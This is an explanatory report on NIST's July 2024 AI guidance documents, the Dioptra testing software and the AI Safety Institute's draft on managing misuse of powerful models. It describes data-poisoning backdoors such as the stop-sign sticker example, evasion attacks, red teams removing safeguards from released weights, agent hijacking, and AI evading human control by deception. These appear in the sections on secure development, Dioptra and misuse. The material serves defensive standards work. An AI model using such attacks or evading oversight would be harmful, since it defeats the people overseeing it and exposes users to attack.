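# The US Commerce Department's July 2024 AI Guidance and the AI Safety Institute's Draft on Model Misuse

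## The executive order and what Commerce released on July 26, 2024

On July 26, 2024, the United States Department of Commerce published three final guidance documents on artificial intelligence, a draft guideline on preventing the deliberate misuse of powerful AI models, and a free software package for testing how well models withstand attacks. Companies were not required to follow the guidance or use the software. July 26 was the 270-day deadline set by Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed on October 30, 2023.

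All five items came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that writes technical standards and guidance. NIST is not a regulator, so other bodies decide whether anyone must use what it publishes.

### What a president can order

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the agencies under his control. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards, 2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional power or on power delegated by Congress. Biden's authority over the executive branch let him tell the Secretary of Commerce to write guidelines by a certain day, but he needed a statute to impose a duty on a private company. A later president can generally revoke an order, and President Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, according to a note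 in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

The last section of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, made all the work subject to existing law and available funding. It also created no right that an outside party could enforce in court, so nobody could have used the order to sue NIST for missing the July 26 deadline. The pressure to meet the deadline came from inside the government, where a new White House AI Council of cabinet members and senior advisers was responsible for making sure agencies delivered on time.

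One part of the order, section 4.2, did apply to companies. In it, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and told Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Those companies had to describe their training plans and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and how the weights were protected. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

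### The models the order singled out

The order's name for these models is "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots. Under section 3(k), a model counts as dual-use if it has all of these features:

- Its training data are broad.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting pieces of its own training data, without labels that people supply. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.
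- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The definition gives three examples of such tasks. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is powerful offensive hacking through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The third is evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation, which need not involve a malicious person, so the definition covers more than misuse.

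A model still qualifies if its developer releases it with safeguards against dangerous use. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents, for example, qualifies if its underlying model could give substantial help in making them once the refusals are removed. One reason, given in Section 4.6, is that when a model's weights are public, people who download them may be able to remove the safeguards. This reason applies less directly to a model that stays on its developer's servers, though thieves can steal weights and users can find ways around refusals.

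A developer can easily look up a model's size and training data, but may not be able to tell whether the model is dangerous enough to meet the definition until training is over. That is probably why the reporting duty in section 4.2 extends to "potential" dual-use models and falls back on a count of computing operations. The size requirement excludes small models from the definition, however dangerous they are.

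The public announcements used the term more loosely. NIST's July 26 press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, describes dual-use foundation models as AI systems that people can use for good or harm, which would cover nearly every AI system.

### Two existing frameworks and a new institute

Biden did not ask NIST to start from nothing. Two of the July documents are companions to frameworks that the agency had already published.

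NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST spent 18 months developing it, drawing on about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. It is for any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sets out four core functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions, for example, would decide who is responsible for the system and under what rules (govern), work out who could be harmed by a wrong answer (map), test how often wrong answers occur (measure), and fix, restrict or drop the system (manage). Governing applies to everything the organization does with AI, while the other functions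 can apply to one system at one stage of its life.

Each organization that uses the framework decides how much risk it will accept, since the framework sets no pass mark. An organization can also write a "profile" that adapts the framework to its own setting or to one kind of technology. The first companion document is a profile for generative AI, models that produce text, images and other content. NIST is now revising the framework.

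The Secure Software Development Framework (NIST SP 800-218) is a set of practices for making software of any kind hard to attack. Its generality is a weakness for AI, because a model's behavior comes from its training data as well as its code, and an attacker can corrupt the model without changing the code. In NIST's example, someone adds bad data to a training set so that a model mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs. The second companion document extends the framework to cover such attacks.

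The draft on misuse came from the US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST. Commerce announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, during an international AI safety summit in Britain. Section 4.1 of the order assigns the guidance work to Commerce and NIST and does not mention an institute; the department set one up to help with that work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists among the institute's tasks developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models and providing environments in which researchers could evaluate new risks. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive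 Leadership*.

In May 2024 Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed problems the institute was to tackle, including a lack of standardized metrics for the most advanced AI and underdeveloped testing methods. The institute's plans included guidelines on evaluations and on reducing risk, and the misuse draft followed two months later. The institute has since changed its name twice. It was called CAISI in July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026), and by November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

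### Matching the release to the order

Each of the five items answers a clause of the order, some more closely than others.

| Item | Clause | What the clause calls for | Status on July 26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | A companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | Final |
| Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models (SP 800-218A) | 4.1(a)(i)(B) | A companion to the Secure Software Development Framework | Final |
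| Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models (NIST AI 800-1) | 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | Guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models | Initial public draft |
| Dioptra | 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Available testing environments, such as testbeds | Software released |
| A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards (NIST AI 100-5) | 11(b)(i) | A plan for promoting and developing AI standards with other countries | Final |

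NIST cited a clause of the order only for Dioptra, the testing software. The other pairings are based on the order's wording, which is unambiguous for the two companion documents and the standards plan.

The misuse draft is a looser fit. Its clause covers safety, security and trustworthiness in general, whereas the draft is about people who set out to do harm, so accidents and plain unreliability fall outside it. The clause also belongs to a larger instruction, which was to establish guidelines that would enable developers to run red-team tests. (That instruction exempted AI in national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum.)

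One request in section 4.1, clause 4.1(a)(i)(C), has no counterpart in the July list. It directed NIST to launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The closest match is NIST GenAI, a program of test problems for generative models that the agency had announced in April, but its pilot focused on distinguishing human-made text and images from machine-made ones rather than measuring whether a model can help build a weapon.

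Other parts of the department had deadlines too. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the fuller release of the same day, the patent office updated its guidance on which AI inventions can be patented, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration gave the White House a report on models with widely available weights. Section 5.2(c)(ii) of the order had called for the patent guidance, and section 4.6 had called for the report.

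### From the April drafts to the July release

NIST had published drafts of the three finished documents for public comment on April 29, 2024, just after the order's 180-day mark. *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order* gave a target of later that year for the final versions. The public had until June 2 to comment, and NIST released the final versions less than eight weeks after that. The April draft of the generative AI profile had 13 risks and more than 400 suggested actions, according to the same announcement, and the July version had 12 risks and just over 200.

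A fourth draft released in April, on labeling, detecting and authenticating content that AI has made or altered, was not part of the July release. Section 4.5 of the order covers synthetic content and sets a separate timetable, with a report due within 240 days of the order and guidance within 180 days after that.

Commerce first released the misuse draft and Dioptra on July 26. The draft's public comment period, which ran to September 9, therefore began on the day the work was due. Whether Commerce met the deadline for the draft depends on which part of 4.1(a)(ii) is applied. The main instruction is to "establish" guidelines within 270 days, and a draft open for comment does little to establish them. But the wording of the sub-clause is "coordinating or developing", and NIST was plainly doing that.

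### What "voluntary" meant

NIST described the misuse draft as a set of voluntary best practices, and the risk framework behind the generative AI profile is also voluntary. A developer could ignore the recommendations in all four documents without breaking any rule, so the guidance would change nothing unless others adopted it.

Companies could do that themselves by adopting the practices or writing them into contracts with their suppliers. Legislators could cite a NIST document in a statute. Biden's order also included several ways to do it, which show that he did not expect all of NIST's work to stay optional.

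Section 10.1 of the executive order told the White House budget office to set minimum risk practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, drawing where appropriate on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The office was also to recommend how agencies should apply those practices to the AI they buy, and to find a way to bring their contracts into line. NIST's advice might therefore become part of the contract terms for companies that wanted to sell AI to an agency, though companies with no federal customers could ignore it.

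Section 4.3 went further for critical infrastructure. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to work the framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Agencies then had 240 days from the guidelines' completion to develop and take steps toward making all or part of them mandatory. Counting from the first deadline, the second period ended in late December 2024, four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

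Section 4.2 of the order tied the red-team guidance to a reporting duty. Companies were to report how their models performed in tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under 4.1(a)(ii), the clause behind the misuse draft. The wording requires companies to report results but does not clearly require them to run the tests. Even so, finished NIST guidance would have shaped what the government saw. Until that guidance existed, companies were to include the results of any red-team testing they had done on a few named dangers, among them biological weapons, software exploits and self-replicating models.

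## The three final documents and the Dioptra testing platform

### The generative AI profile

The generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) covers more kinds of harm than anything else in the July release. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which has the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests 212 actions for managing them. Since the April draft, NIST had cut about half the actions but shortened the list of risks by only one. The 12 risks are:

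- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence, often called hallucination.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime.
- Data privacy: leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it.
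- Environmental impacts: damage from the heavy computing that models need.
- Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse results for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform.
- Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, or growing emotionally attached to it.
- Information integrity: false or misleading content on a large scale, whether or not anyone means to deceive.
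- Information security: help for hackers, and new weak points in AI systems themselves.
- Intellectual property: copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content: synthetic child sexual abuse material, and sexual images of adults without their consent.
- Value chain and component integration: data, models and software from other suppliers that nobody has properly checked.

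NIST listed only risks for which evidence existed in 2024 and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. That is probably why the list has no entry for a model that evades human control, although Biden's order gives this as an example of a dangerous capability. The evidence is also dated. For instance, the biological weapons studies NIST cited, which found that language models gave little help beyond what a search engine offers, tested models that are now more than two years old.

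NIST groups the actions by the framework's four functions. The framework divides each function into numbered outcomes called subcategories, and NIST suggests actions under 49 of them. The label GV-1.3-002, for example, means the second action under subcategory 1.3 of the govern function. NIST also lists the risks each action addresses.

| Function | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | GV-1.3-007: plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk |
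| Map | 39 | MP-4.1-007: re-evaluate models adapted from another company's model |
| Measure | 72 | MS-2.7-007: red-team the system against attacks such as data poisoning |
| Manage | 43 | MG-2.4-004: set criteria for switching a system off |

NIST does not expect any organization to carry out all 212 actions. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot can skip many of those meant for developers.

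The number of actions for a risk is a poor guide to how serious NIST thinks it is. About a third of the actions are labeled as information integrity, while only four are labeled as environmental. Many of the information integrity actions concern provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and who changed it. Provenance was one of four topics NIST gave the public working group behind the profile, along with governance, testing before release, and incident disclosure.

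Confabulation shows how a reader gets from a risk to something to do about it. A language model produces text by predicting the next word from patterns in its training data, and a likely sequence of words may be true or false. The model may also produce false citations or faulty reasoning that makes the error more convincing. NIST's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Eighteen actions carry the confabulation label, and a hospital considering such a tool might start with three of them:

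- GV-1.3-002 is to set minimum performance thresholds and use them in deciding whether to deploy the system. The hospital might require that no more than one summary in 500 contain an invented fact.
- MS-2.5-003 is to check the sources and citations in the system's output, both before release and during use.
- MG-4.1-002 is to monitor the system after release and evaluate whether the monitoring works.

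The one-in-500 figure is invented because NIST gives no thresholds, so two hospitals could follow the same three actions and accept very different error rates. The labels can also be misleading. A hospital that searched only for the confabulation label would find none of the 39 map actions. It would miss MP-2.3-001, which calls for comparing a system's output with known facts, because NIST filed that action under information integrity.

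The Trump administration has since ordered changes to the framework behind the profile. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, instructs NIST to remove three subjects from the framework: misinformation, climate change, and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion". NIST (2026) quotes this instruction in a presentation dated March 27.

The instruction names the framework only, but the profile repeats some of the framework's text. Subcategory 1.2 of the map function, for example, calls for the people who assess a system to reflect demographic diversity. Three of the profile's 12 risks are also close to the subjects on the White House's list:

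- The information integrity entry discusses misinformation by name.
- The bias entry is about discrimination and unequal performance, so whether it would survive depends on how broadly NIST reads "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion".
- The environmental entry discusses energy use and carbon emissions but never mentions climate change. NIST could leave it alone if it took the instruction literally.

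In the March 2026 presentation, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. Until the new version appears, the profile is based on the 2023 text.

### Secure development of AI models

The second document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), deals only with cybersecurity. It is for organizations that develop models, organizations that build software on those models, and buyers of that software. It supplements the general Secure Software Development Framework, so readers need both documents.

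The general framework groups its practices under four headings: preparing the organization, protecting software, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice consists of tasks. For AI, Booth and colleagues give every task a high, medium or low priority and add advice where needed. One existing task, PS.1.1, is to store code so that only the people and tools that need it have access. The AI version extends this to model weights and to reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. Other tasks, such as choosing secure default settings, needed no additions.

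Six tasks are new. PO.5.3 covers continuously monitoring development environments for suspicious activity. PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 cover protecting training data and model weights from theft and tampering. For weights, the suggested measures include encryption, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. Developers should also consider preventing all human access to the weights. The other three tasks make up a new practice, PW.3, for checking data before use.

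PW.3 is mainly a response to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the training examples, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some control over the result. If an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labeled as speed limit signs, the model may learn to associate the sticker with speed limit signs and still classify ordinary stop signs correctly. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because their pictures have no stickers.

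A developer who finds the problem after training may have to rebuild the model, which can be slow and expensive. Under PW.3.1, a high-priority task, the developer therefore checks the data first:

1. Verify where the data came from and whether anyone has altered them. One way is to compare a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash that the publisher gives. A mismatch reveals a change, but a match is no help if the publisher's own copy was bad.
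2. Analyze the data for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias or excessive sameness. Software that looks for anomalies might flag a stop sign with the wrong label.
3. Remove or correct suspicious examples, and consider having a person look through the data as well.

The other two tasks have medium priority. PW.3.2 is to record the origin of all data and note where it is unknown, and PW.3.3 is to include examples of attacks in the training and test data so that the model learns to withstand them.

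These checks reduce the danger but don't remove it. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that developers often cannot trace where data came from, and NIST warns in the generative AI profile that training sets may be too large for people to vet. A careful attacker can also choose examples that look normal. The guidance covers what to do but not how, so it doesn't help developers decide how many suspicious examples are too many or which detection method works best. NIST was considering adding examples of the "how" to a later version. The guidance also doesn't cover deployment, so a company that runs a finished model needs other advice on operating it safely.

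NIST lists SP 800-218A as final but is revising the general framework it supplements. A draft of version 1.2 came out for comment on December 17, 2025, according to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, and was still a draft in April 2026. NIST released it under Executive Order 14306, a cybersecurity order that President Trump signed in June 2025. The AI supplement's advice on poisoning and weights would still make sense alongside a new version, but the supplement uses the task numbers and wording of version 1.1, so NIST would have to update the cross-references wherever the general tasks change.

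### The plan for global work on AI standards

A technical standard is a document in which a recognized body sets out agreed rules or guidelines for common use. Most are voluntary, though a government can write one into its regulations. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), or NIST AI 100-5, covers which AI standards the world needs and how Americans should help write them, but contains no standards itself.

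NIST sorted possible subjects by urgency and by whether the science was ready:

- Urgent and ready: terminology, testing methods, records of where digital content came from, risk management, security and privacy, information about systems and their data, training-data practices, and plans for responding to incidents.
- Needed, but not yet ready: measuring the energy that models use, checking whether products meet a standard, and shared datasets for testing.
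- Needed, but requiring much more basic research: explaining why a model produced a given output, and arranging how people and AI systems make decisions together.

The sorting reflects a concern that a standard written before the science is ready could be useless or even incoherent. Some subjects in the first group are only partly ready. The group includes testing methods, for example, but NIST judged that red-teaming might need more study before anyone could standardize it. Any red-team guidelines written to meet the deadline in Biden's order would therefore probably have been provisional.

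The plan proposes three kinds of work. The first is doing the research that standards depend on and helping to write the standards. The second is bringing in more people, including experts from low- and middle-income countries, through training, funding and wider access to documents. The third is persuading other governments to favor standards that many parties develop by consensus.

NIST addressed all this to companies, universities and civil society groups as well as to the government. In the United States, private organizations lead most standards work, and federal agencies are among many participants. The government's role included steering research, sending staff to standards meetings, supporting other countries through foreign aid, and raising the subject in diplomacy. This makes it hard to say who would be at fault if little happened. The firmest commitment was NIST's promise to report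 to the president within 180 days on what the government had done. The 180 days ended on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order that had called for the report.

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* remained in use after the order ended. A new edition with "minor editorial updates" came out in April 2025 (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), and a 2026 NIST report on measuring the effects of AI standards still cites the plan. NIST's general approach has not changed either. In slides from March 2026, the agency still favors voluntary, industry-led standards (NIST, 2026).

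NIST has also begun a pilot project that fits the plan's first group of subjects. It writes early texts called "zero drafts" and intends to pass them to standards organizations as a starting point. NIST says that by late March 2026 it had released outlines of two, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models. It now links the project to the AI Action Plan's call to press for international approaches "that promote innovation", whereas the 2024 plan gave prominence to human rights and the needs of poorer countries.

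### Dioptra

Dioptra is software for measuring how much an attack damages a model's performance and how much a defense helps. It predates Biden's order: *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described a system in which researchers could swap datasets, models, attacks and defenses. Open-source development began in 2022, a NIST spokesperson said in SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, and the software remained an early test version until July 26, 2024. Version 1.0.0 added a web interface, user accounts and a record of everything that goes into each experiment.

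NIST built Dioptra around three kinds of attack. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022) traces them to a classification the agency published in 2019. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a trained model, such as by adding faint noise to a picture. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data. In an oracle attack, someone repeatedly queries the model to learn about its parameters or its training data.

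A test of an evasion attack on a model that reads road signs might go as follows:

1. Choose the trained model and a set of labeled pictures that it has not seen.
2. Run the model on the unaltered pictures and record how many it gets right.
3. Apply the attack, changing each picture slightly so that a person still sees the same sign but the model is likely to misread it. Run the model again.
4. Add a defense, such as retraining the model on altered pictures, and repeat both runs.
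5. Compare the four results.

These invented figures show what the tester might find:

| | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defense | 96% | 31% |
| With the defense | 93% | 78% |

Here the attack lowers the original model's accuracy by 65 percentage points and the defended model's by 15. But the defense also causes the model to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which a tester who measured only the attacked pictures would miss.

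Poisoning requires a different comparison because the attack comes before training. The tester trains one copy of the model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then gives both the same test.

NIST's *Dioptra Components* names the parts that carry out such a test. Plugins are pieces of Python code for tasks like loading images or applying an attack. An entrypoint links them into a sequence and leaves settings, such as the strength of the attack, for the tester to fill in. The tester then submits the sequence as a job, which waits in a queue until a program called a worker runs it. Dioptra stores the measurements and any files the job produces, and groups related jobs into an experiment.

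A researcher could write a short program to do one such test without Dioptra. The platform becomes more useful as the number of combinations grows, which NIST's *Dioptra Overview* calls a "combinatorial explosion". Five models, four datasets, six attacks and five defenses would make 600 combinations. A full record of each run lets someone else repeat the test, such as a buyer who wants to check a developer's claims. The software can run only small jobs on a laptop, according to NIST's *Architecture Overview*. SC Media reported that NIST officially tested version 1.0.0 on a server with four graphics processors.

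Dioptra is less suited to large language models than to image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category. NIST originally built it for classifiers, though users can adapt it to other kinds of models, such as speech recognition. The software can score a classifier's answers automatically because a picture of a stop sign, for example, has one correct label. A chatbot can answer a question in many acceptable ways, and an attack on it may be a cleverly worded request. Testers can write plugins that send prompts to a chatbot and grade its replies, and Dioptra can organize and record the runs. But testers still have to do most of the work themselves, by finding good attacks and a reliable way to grade the replies.

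The generative AI profile makes Dioptra sound more capable than it is. In action MS-2.3-004, NIST suggests a testing environment "such as NIST Dioptra" for seven of the 12 risks, including confabulation and help with biological weapons. A hospital that installed Dioptra would still need a test for false medical summaries.

NIST's *Dioptra* project page lists a later version, 1.1.0, and the software is still free, but the agency has been building other tools for the newest systems. A March 2026 NIST presentation covers tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the AI Safety Institute was then called, and does not mention Dioptra. CAISI had built a replica of Google's office software to see whether attackers could hijack AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It had also built a system that keeps refining its attacks, because security tests often make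 models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt. A model that withstands the attacks in a Dioptra test may likewise fail against stronger ones.

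## The first draft on preventing misuse of powerful models

Testers use Dioptra to measure how attacks affect a model's performance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1, deals with people who deliberately use a working model to harm others. These harms include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, deception, and sexual imagery of children or of real people who have not consented.

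The draft does not cover bias, hallucination or accidents, for which the institute refers readers to other guidance, such as the generative AI profile. It also excludes small specialized models, although the institute acknowledges that people can misuse some image generators of this kind. The draft therefore covers sexual imagery only when a large general-purpose model produces it.

The institute wrote the draft mainly for the company that first trains a model, because it has the most control over what the model can do, what safeguards it has and who can use it. A cloud provider that runs the model for the developer shares some of the responsibility. Businesses that build products on the model, outside evaluators and government agencies also have a role in preventing misuse, but the draft contains little advice for them.

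### Why misuse risk is hard to measure

Before making any recommendations, the institute lists seven difficulties:

1. Foundation models have so many uses that developers struggle to foresee every misuse.
2. Skill at one task may be poor evidence of skill at another, even a similar one. A cheap early test can suggest a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm.
3. More data, computing power or parameters often improve a model, but nobody can predict precisely how they will affect a particular risk.
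4. A measured capability does not translate directly into real-world harm.
5. Developers lack good ways to test whether safeguards work under real conditions.
6. Few people have the expertise to judge some risks, and information about subjects such as chemical weapons may be secret.
7. Testers cannot easily imitate real attackers, who may have more time or rarer skills. Some realistic tests would also be dangerous or unethical.

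The gap between capability and harm matters most, because a developer can test what a model can do but has to estimate the harm that would result. Someone who learns from a model how to make a weapon may still need equipment, materials and a way to deliver it. Controls on those materials may affect the danger more than the model does, and the attacker may already have better tools.

Two biology studies from February 2026 illustrate the gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants with AI models and the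 internet, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

The models may still have helped in the laboratory. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models also date from mid-2025. But a developer who had seen only the computer-based results would probably have expected a much bigger difference in the laboratory.

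### How the draft is laid out

The draft has seven objectives, which are outcomes for a developer to aim at, and 21 practices for achieving them. Each practice comes with recommendations on how to do it well and a list of documentation, meaning records that the developer could share to show what it did. The shortest entry looks like this in paraphrase:

- **Objective 6:** Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment.
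- **Practice 6.5:** Create bounties for issues related to misuse risk.
- **Recommendation:** Reward researchers who find vulnerabilities and disclose them under the developer's policy.
- **Documentation:** The terms of the bounties and details of how to submit a vulnerability.

Developers can substitute their own practices, but the institute suggests that they keep similar records and explain why the alternatives work at least as well.

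A hypothetical case, with invented figures, shows how the practices fit together. A company is planning a model that will be much better than its current one at finding software flaws. It could host the model on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it could release the weights for anyone to download. Security researchers would like the weights because they could then study and adapt the model freely.

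### Threat profiles and risk thresholds

Objective 1 is to anticipate misuse. Under practice 1.1, the developer keeps a list of threat profiles, each covering a dangerous capability, who might use it and what they might do with it. One of the company's profiles describes a criminal gang with little expertise that uses the model's ability to find flaws to extort money from mid-sized businesses. The institute suggests asking outside experts to look for threats missing from the list.

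Practice 1.2 is to assess the impact of each threat. The developer estimates how much more the model would help attackers than what they could already use, such as other models, and how often they might try. It also considers whether defenses elsewhere would stop the harm anyway. The company estimates that gangs of this kind have a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million in damage with existing tools. With unrestricted use of the new model, the chance would be 18%, an increase of 8 percentage points.

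The model does not exist yet, so that figure depends on a forecast. Practice 1.3 is to estimate a planned model's dangerous capabilities from those of similar models. If the forecast is uncertain and the risk could be serious, the developer should consider testing the model at intervals during development.

Objective 2 is to plan. Practice 2.1 reads, "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable." The developer sets this threshold for each threat profile, weighing the model's benefits against the risk and considering any legal duties. Most of the later decisions depend on these thresholds, but the institute doesn't suggest a figure or an upper limit.

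For this practice the institute cites *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which is a level of skill at which a model needs more protection. The company chooses a risk threshold under which the model must not raise the yearly chance of $100 million in damage by more than 1 percentage point.

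Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A regulator set that figure, and Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are also the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions, so they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

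*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still work mostly with capability thresholds. When developers do estimate added risk, they use different baselines, including human performance, their own earlier models and competitors' models. Two companies with the same 1-point limit could therefore mean different things by it.

A developer can also move its threshold. The institute recommends refining thresholds continuously, for reasons that include an increase in expected benefits. Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of thresholds is that they help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. Much of that advantage disappears if a company can raise its threshold after a bad test result.

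Practice 2.2 is to draw up a roadmap with goals and dates for security and safeguards, and a plan for changing course if the risks grow faster than the protections. The company schedules its security work before training and leaves undecided whether to release the weights.

### Theft, before the model exists

Objective 3 is to manage the risk of model theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Under practice 3.1, the developer assesses how likely each kind of attacker, including its own employees, is to steal the model.

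Practice 3.2 is to compare the predicted risk with the developer's tolerance before building a more dangerous model. The developer estimates the risk by combining the model's expected capabilities with the probability of theft. If the risk exceeds the tolerance, the institute recommends that the developer "adjust or halt" development until it no longer does. Unlike many recommendations in the draft, this one does not begin with "consider".

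The company estimates a 20% chance that the gang will obtain a stolen copy of the model, which would add 8 points of risk in the gang's hands. The institute gives no formula for combining these numbers, so the company multiplies them. The result, 1.6 points, exceeds the 1-point limit, and the company postpones training.

Practice 3.3 is to maintain enough security to prevent theft. The company gives fewer employees access to the weights, blocks large transfers of data out of its network, and reassesses the risk. It now puts the chance of theft at 5%, which adds 0.4 points, so it goes ahead with training. If it had first estimated 10%, the added risk would have been 0.8 points and it would not have stopped training at all. Outsiders would have trouble telling which estimate was right.

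### Capability tests and red teams

Objective 4 is to measure the risk of misuse once there is a model to test. Practice 4.1 covers the model's capabilities. Because accurate tests can be expensive or dangerous, the institute describes several shortcuts:

- Compare the model with an existing one whose risks are known. If the two perform alike on a broad range of tests, the older results may be good enough.
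- Use a safe task that closely resembles the dangerous one.
- Start with a cheap test that is easier than the real task. A model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous skill, while one that passes needs a more precise test.

The developer should also keep test questions out of the training data, since a model that has seen the answers will get a misleading score. Testers should try to get the best performance they can from the model, because an attacker with the weights could combine it with other tools. If an attacker might try harder than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference. The institute does not require any particular test or set a passing score.

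After its model passes the inexpensive test, the company tries it on a mock business network with the safeguards off. The model does slightly worse than expected, so the company lowers its estimate of the added risk from 8 points to 6.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a real test of this kind in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest mock network in every completed run. The result is good evidence of what someone who stole those models could do, but weaker evidence of what a customer could do with the public versions, which have safeguards.

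Practice 4.2 recommends using red teams to test whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards. Before a developer concludes that attackers are unlikely to succeed, it should check that a well-resourced red team has tried and failed under realistic conditions. The institute recommends outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" of the developer and have no reason to want the test to fail. They should know their goals in advance and have at least as much information about the system as an attacker would.

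Real attackers may have more time or skill than the red team, so the developer should allow for that when it interprets the results, or make the team's task easier. It should also find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. The company hires an outside team for six weeks. Through the hosted service, the team gets only a little help before the monitoring software blocks it. With access to the weights, it removes the safeguards in a few days. A gang could spend longer than six weeks on the hosted service, so the company assumes that some gangs will get through and adds 0.3 points of risk for them.

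### Choosing between hosted access and released weights

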